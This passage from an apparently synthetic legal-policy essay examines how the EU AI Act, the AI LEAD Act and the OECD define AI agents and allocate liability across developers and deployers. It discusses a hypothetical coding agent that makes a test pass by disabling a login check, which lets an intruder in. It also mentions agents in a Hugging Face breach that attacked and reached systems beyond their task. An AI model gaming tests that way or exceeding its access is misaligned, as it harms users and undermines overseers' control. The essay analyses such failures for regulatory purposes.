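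| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Software that makes or assists in decisions, alone or inside a larger system | Developers and deployers |

The texts that distinguish agents most carefully from other AI create no duties. The texts that create duties, or would if adopted, place them on people and organisations.

### Whether official definitions misdescribe the technology

Osmond and Jego argue that lawmakers have misunderstood how agents work. They say official definitions confuse what a model can do with how a system is built, and describe statistical text prediction as if it were human thought. They think the resulting rules leave out what makes a system agentic, namely its system prompts, permissions, sandboxing and orchestration code (the part of the scaffold that runs the loop).

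Osmond and Jego claim that autonomy is a change of structure rather than a matter of degree. An ordinary language model produces an answer once, while an agent works in a loop of tool calls and results. They therefore reject phrases such as "varying levels of autonomy", which appear in the EU, OECD and NIST definitions.

They are right that the loop makes a difference. A model that suggests a fix for the login code only once can't respond if the fix fails. With a loop, it can receive the test result and produce another fix. A longer or more accurate single answer wouldn't have the same effect.

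Agents with the same loop can still differ in how much human approval they need. Suppose a coding agent makes 20 tool calls. One company requires approval for all 20, another only for the 4 that change files, and a third for none. A regulator would have good reason to distinguish these cases. Nannini and colleagues interpret the EU's phrase as a range from systems that need confirmation for every action to systems that need none.

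Osmond and Jego themselves still rely on degrees of agency. They describe an older model with a loop and database access as "highly agentic", define agentic AI as working with "minimal human intervention", and sort agents into levels when they complain that regulators overlook Level 3. It would be better to separate two criteria, both of which a law can use: whether a system has a loop, which is a question of structure, and how much freedom it has within that loop, which is a question of degree.

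Another problem is that their definition, taken literally, excludes products that misbehave, which a legal definition has to cover. They build it from the documentation of six companies that develop agents, and companies naturally describe how their products should behave. The definition includes "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails", so the agents that attacked Hugging Face wouldn't count as agentic AI, since the attack was outside their task.

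Osmond and Jego make a similar assumption when they criticise the ICO, which warned that the purposes of an agentic system might be too wide. They reply that a system is "strictly bound" by its prompt and the tools that people give it, so whoever failed to restrict them is at fault. They may be right about the fault, but a model can act against its prompt, and the agents in the Hugging Face breach reached systems that nobody had meant to give them. The ICO may also have meant the purposes that an organisation chooses, in which case Osmond and Jego hardly disagree with it.

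Osmond and Jego also complain that the EDPS definition creates a safe harbour, because a single agent with tools wouldn't count as agentic AI. This would be a serious fault in a statute, but it makes little difference here because no duty depends on which term applies. Osmond and Jego acknowledge that the EDPS text isn't binding, and under the EU AI Act a company can't avoid its duties by showing that its system is only an "AI agent".

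Osmond and Jego make a stronger argument about the Act's concept of intended purpose. A provider has to consider what its system is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. Osmond and Jego say that a provider can't do this for an agent, because an agent works out its own steps, which makes them unforeseeable. This doesn't strictly follow, because a provider may be unable to predict which file an agent will delete and still foresee that an agent with permission to delete files may delete the wrong one.

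The difficulty arises again when the agent can write and run its own code, because it can then take a very wide range of actions. If a developer asked the coding agent to write a script that ranks job applicants, the product might move from a lightly regulated use to a high-risk one without any change to its software.

### One coding agent from three companies

Osmond and Jego's last objection is that the roles of provider and deployer are no longer distinct when several companies contribute to one agent. In their example, a company takes a freely available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. They think the Act gives no clear way to attribute liability for what happens next.

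The roles fit the example better than this suggests. According to Nannini and colleagues, the company has built a new AI system, so it is the system's provider as well as its deployer, and the model's developer keeps its own separate duties. Duties under the Act are also different from liability for damage, and they list the EU's revised Product Liability Directive as a separate law that providers of agents must follow.

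The login repair becomes a harder case if three companies are involved. Company A trains the model. Company B sells the scaffold, connected to A's model, under its own name. Company C employs the developer and writes the permission rules, which allow edits without approval. The agent then makes the test pass by switching off the login check, and an intruder gets in.

| Definition | What the agent is | A | B | C |
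|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | One model inside one AI system | Provider of the model | Provider of the system | Deployer |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Two AI systems, one inside the other, and possibly a third | Developer | Developer | Deployer, and possibly a developer too |
| OECD | One AI agent, or agentic AI if the sub-agent counts | No role | No role | No role |

The EU definitions are the clearest about roles, but they have little effect here. Coding isn't on the Act's high-risk list, so B and C have few duties under the Act that would have prevented this edit. If C were a security company that sold permission rules to the developer's employer, it wouldn't obviously be either a "provider" or a "deployer".

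The AI LEAD Act would count more systems. A's model and B's product, which contains it, both make decisions. If C uses an automatic classifier to decide which edits to let through, C may also have built an AI system, because the classifier is software that makes decisions. The injured customer could sue A or B over a defective design, and could sue C if it misused the product or modified it without authorisation. If B's product offered a setting for skipping approvals, C would argue that it had only used the product as designed. Deployers could also ask a court to dismiss them from a case when the developer is available and solvent.

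The OECD's distinction doesn't depend on which company supplied which part. It would matter only if a law imposed stricter rules on agentic AI. C could then perhaps avoid those rules by turning off sub-agents, even though this wouldn't make the edit any safer.

None of these definitions determines who caused the break-in. To decide that, a court would need to know what A and B had told their customers about this kind of failure, and why C had switched off approvals. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports on a discussion in Washington where legal experts expected liability to be harder to establish when several parties had modified an open model. The speakers defined an agent as a model together with the software around it, but they expected lawyers to ignore that boundary. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said lawyers would pursue the company rather than the model.

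Contracts may matter more than definitions in deciding which of the three ends up paying. Dickinson Wright reports that a large AI provider's updated terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Terms like these could let A or B shift the cost to C, although a contract between companies wouldn't normally stop the injured customer from suing any of them.

### Defining agents or regulating what they do

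Some laws need a definition of an agent. A right for agents to use a shopping site is meaningless unless the site can tell which software has that right. A national standard for finding agents on hospital networks also has to specify what to look for. In both cases, the definition can be narrow and practical. Warner's definition, which depends on the user's authorisation, can work without settling whether the model or the whole product is the agent.

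Those who want to place duties on the AI itself have the greatest need for a definition. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* defends a proposal to make AI agents "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily any rights. A court could then find that an AI, like a person, had broken competition law. The article contrasts this with a more modest approach, in which an AI agent breaks the law if it does something that would be illegal for a human. The modest approach only requires a court to judge an action, but the full proposal would have to specify which instances, weights or records make up one agent, because the holder of a duty must still exist when the duty is due. Arbel and colleagues call this the problem of thick identity.

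For most other purposes, companies can avoid a general definition of an agent by changing their designs slightly. Suppose a law covered any system that took at least five steps without human approval. A company could add an approval button after every fourth step. A 20-step task would then need only four clicks, which would protect nobody if the developer didn't read what they were approving. A law could also miss a dangerous system because it had no language model, or cover a harmless one because its seller called it an agent.

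Regulating effects avoids this problem. A law against breaking into computers can apply whether the intruder used a script, a model or a thousand instances on a message board. The Hawley–Murphy bill largely takes this approach, since it mainly covers hacking. But such laws mostly operate after the damage, and they deter a company only if it can foresee the damage and afford to pay for it.

Regulating by function works earlier, as when the EU lists recruitment software as a high-risk use. But general-purpose agents can change function from one request to the next. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers keep a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This is sensible, but nobody can list everything a program might do if it can write and run any code, so the inventory can be complete only if something else limits the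 agent.

Permissions can supply that limit. Nannini and colleagues favour enforcing them outside the model, so that the agent can't remove a restriction by producing different text. In the login repair, a rule requiring a second person to approve any edit to the login code would apply regardless of who supplied the model or whether we counted one agent or two. An inspector could check it without having to define an agent. The rule would still work only if somebody kept it switched on, the sandbox contained the agent, and the second person actually read the edit.

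Permission rules also have to specify what holds the permission, such as an instance, a user account or a company's whole system. A rule for each account is easy to enforce, but it treats a hundred instances using one account as a single agent, so one instance could use access that the company meant for another. A rule for each instance is more precise but requires better records. Regulators can choose whichever rule would limit the damage more, and their choice can be different for a hospital than for a shopping site.
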